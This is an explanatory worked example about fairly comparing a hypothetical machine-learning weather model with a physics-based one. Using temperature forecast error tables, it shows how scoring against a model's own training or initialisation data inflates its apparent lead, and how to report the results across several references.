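Suppose an evaluator compares Alder, a machine-learning model, with Birch, a physics-based one. The test covers three-day forecasts of 2-metre temperature over land, started every third day in 2025. The evaluator uses the UK Met Office's analysis as the main reference because neither model was trained on it or initialised from it, and converts every field directly to a 0.25° grid.

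| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ERA5, 1979–2020 | None |
| Fine-tuning or adjustment | ECMWF analyses, 2021–2023 | Developers adjusted its formulas using ECMWF analyses, 2019–2023 |
| Starting data | ECMWF analysis, 00 UTC | ECMWF analysis, 00 UTC |
| Latest observations in the starting data | 3 hours after the start | 3 hours after the start |
| Original grid | 0.25° | 0.1° |
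| Headline reference | Met Office analysis | Met Office analysis |

The row on adjustment matters because developers of physics-based models also tune them with scores in mind, as Dueben and colleagues point out. WP-MIP publishes a similar table for its machine-learning models. Five of the six trained on ERA5, and four of those were fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses, so either dataset would be a poor sole reference for comparing them with physics-based models.

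The results table has one row per reference. Negative differences mean Alder has the lower error, and brackets give 95% intervals from the paired test.

| Reference | Link to the models | Alder, RMSE (°C) | Birch, RMSE (°C) | Difference (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office analysis (headline) | No direct link | 1.52 | 1.60 | −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) |
| ERA5 | Alder trained on it | 1.20 | 1.46 | −0.26 (−0.29 to −0.23) |
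| ECMWF analysis | Both started from it, and developers tuned both with it | 1.25 | 1.31 | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) |
| Stations | Both ECMWF datasets use many of the readings | 2.10 | 2.08 | +0.02 (−0.02 to +0.06) |

The evaluator could summarise the results like this: "Alder's errors were 5% lower than Birch's against an analysis that neither model used for training or initial conditions. They were also 5% lower against ECMWF's analysis and 18% lower against ERA5, Alder's training data. At stations, the difference was too small to rank the models."

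If the evaluator had used only ERA5, Alder's lead would have appeared more than three times as large as in the headline comparison. Under the usual convention, the evaluator would have compared Alder's error of 1.20 °C against ERA5 with Birch's error of 1.31 °C against ECMWF's analysis, and Alder would have led by 8%.

The station result does not reverse the ranking, because its interval includes zero. If Birch instead led at the stations by 0.10 °C, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14 °C, the evaluator should not name an overall winner. The report should then give equal prominence to Alder's lead against the three analyses and Birch's lead at the stations.
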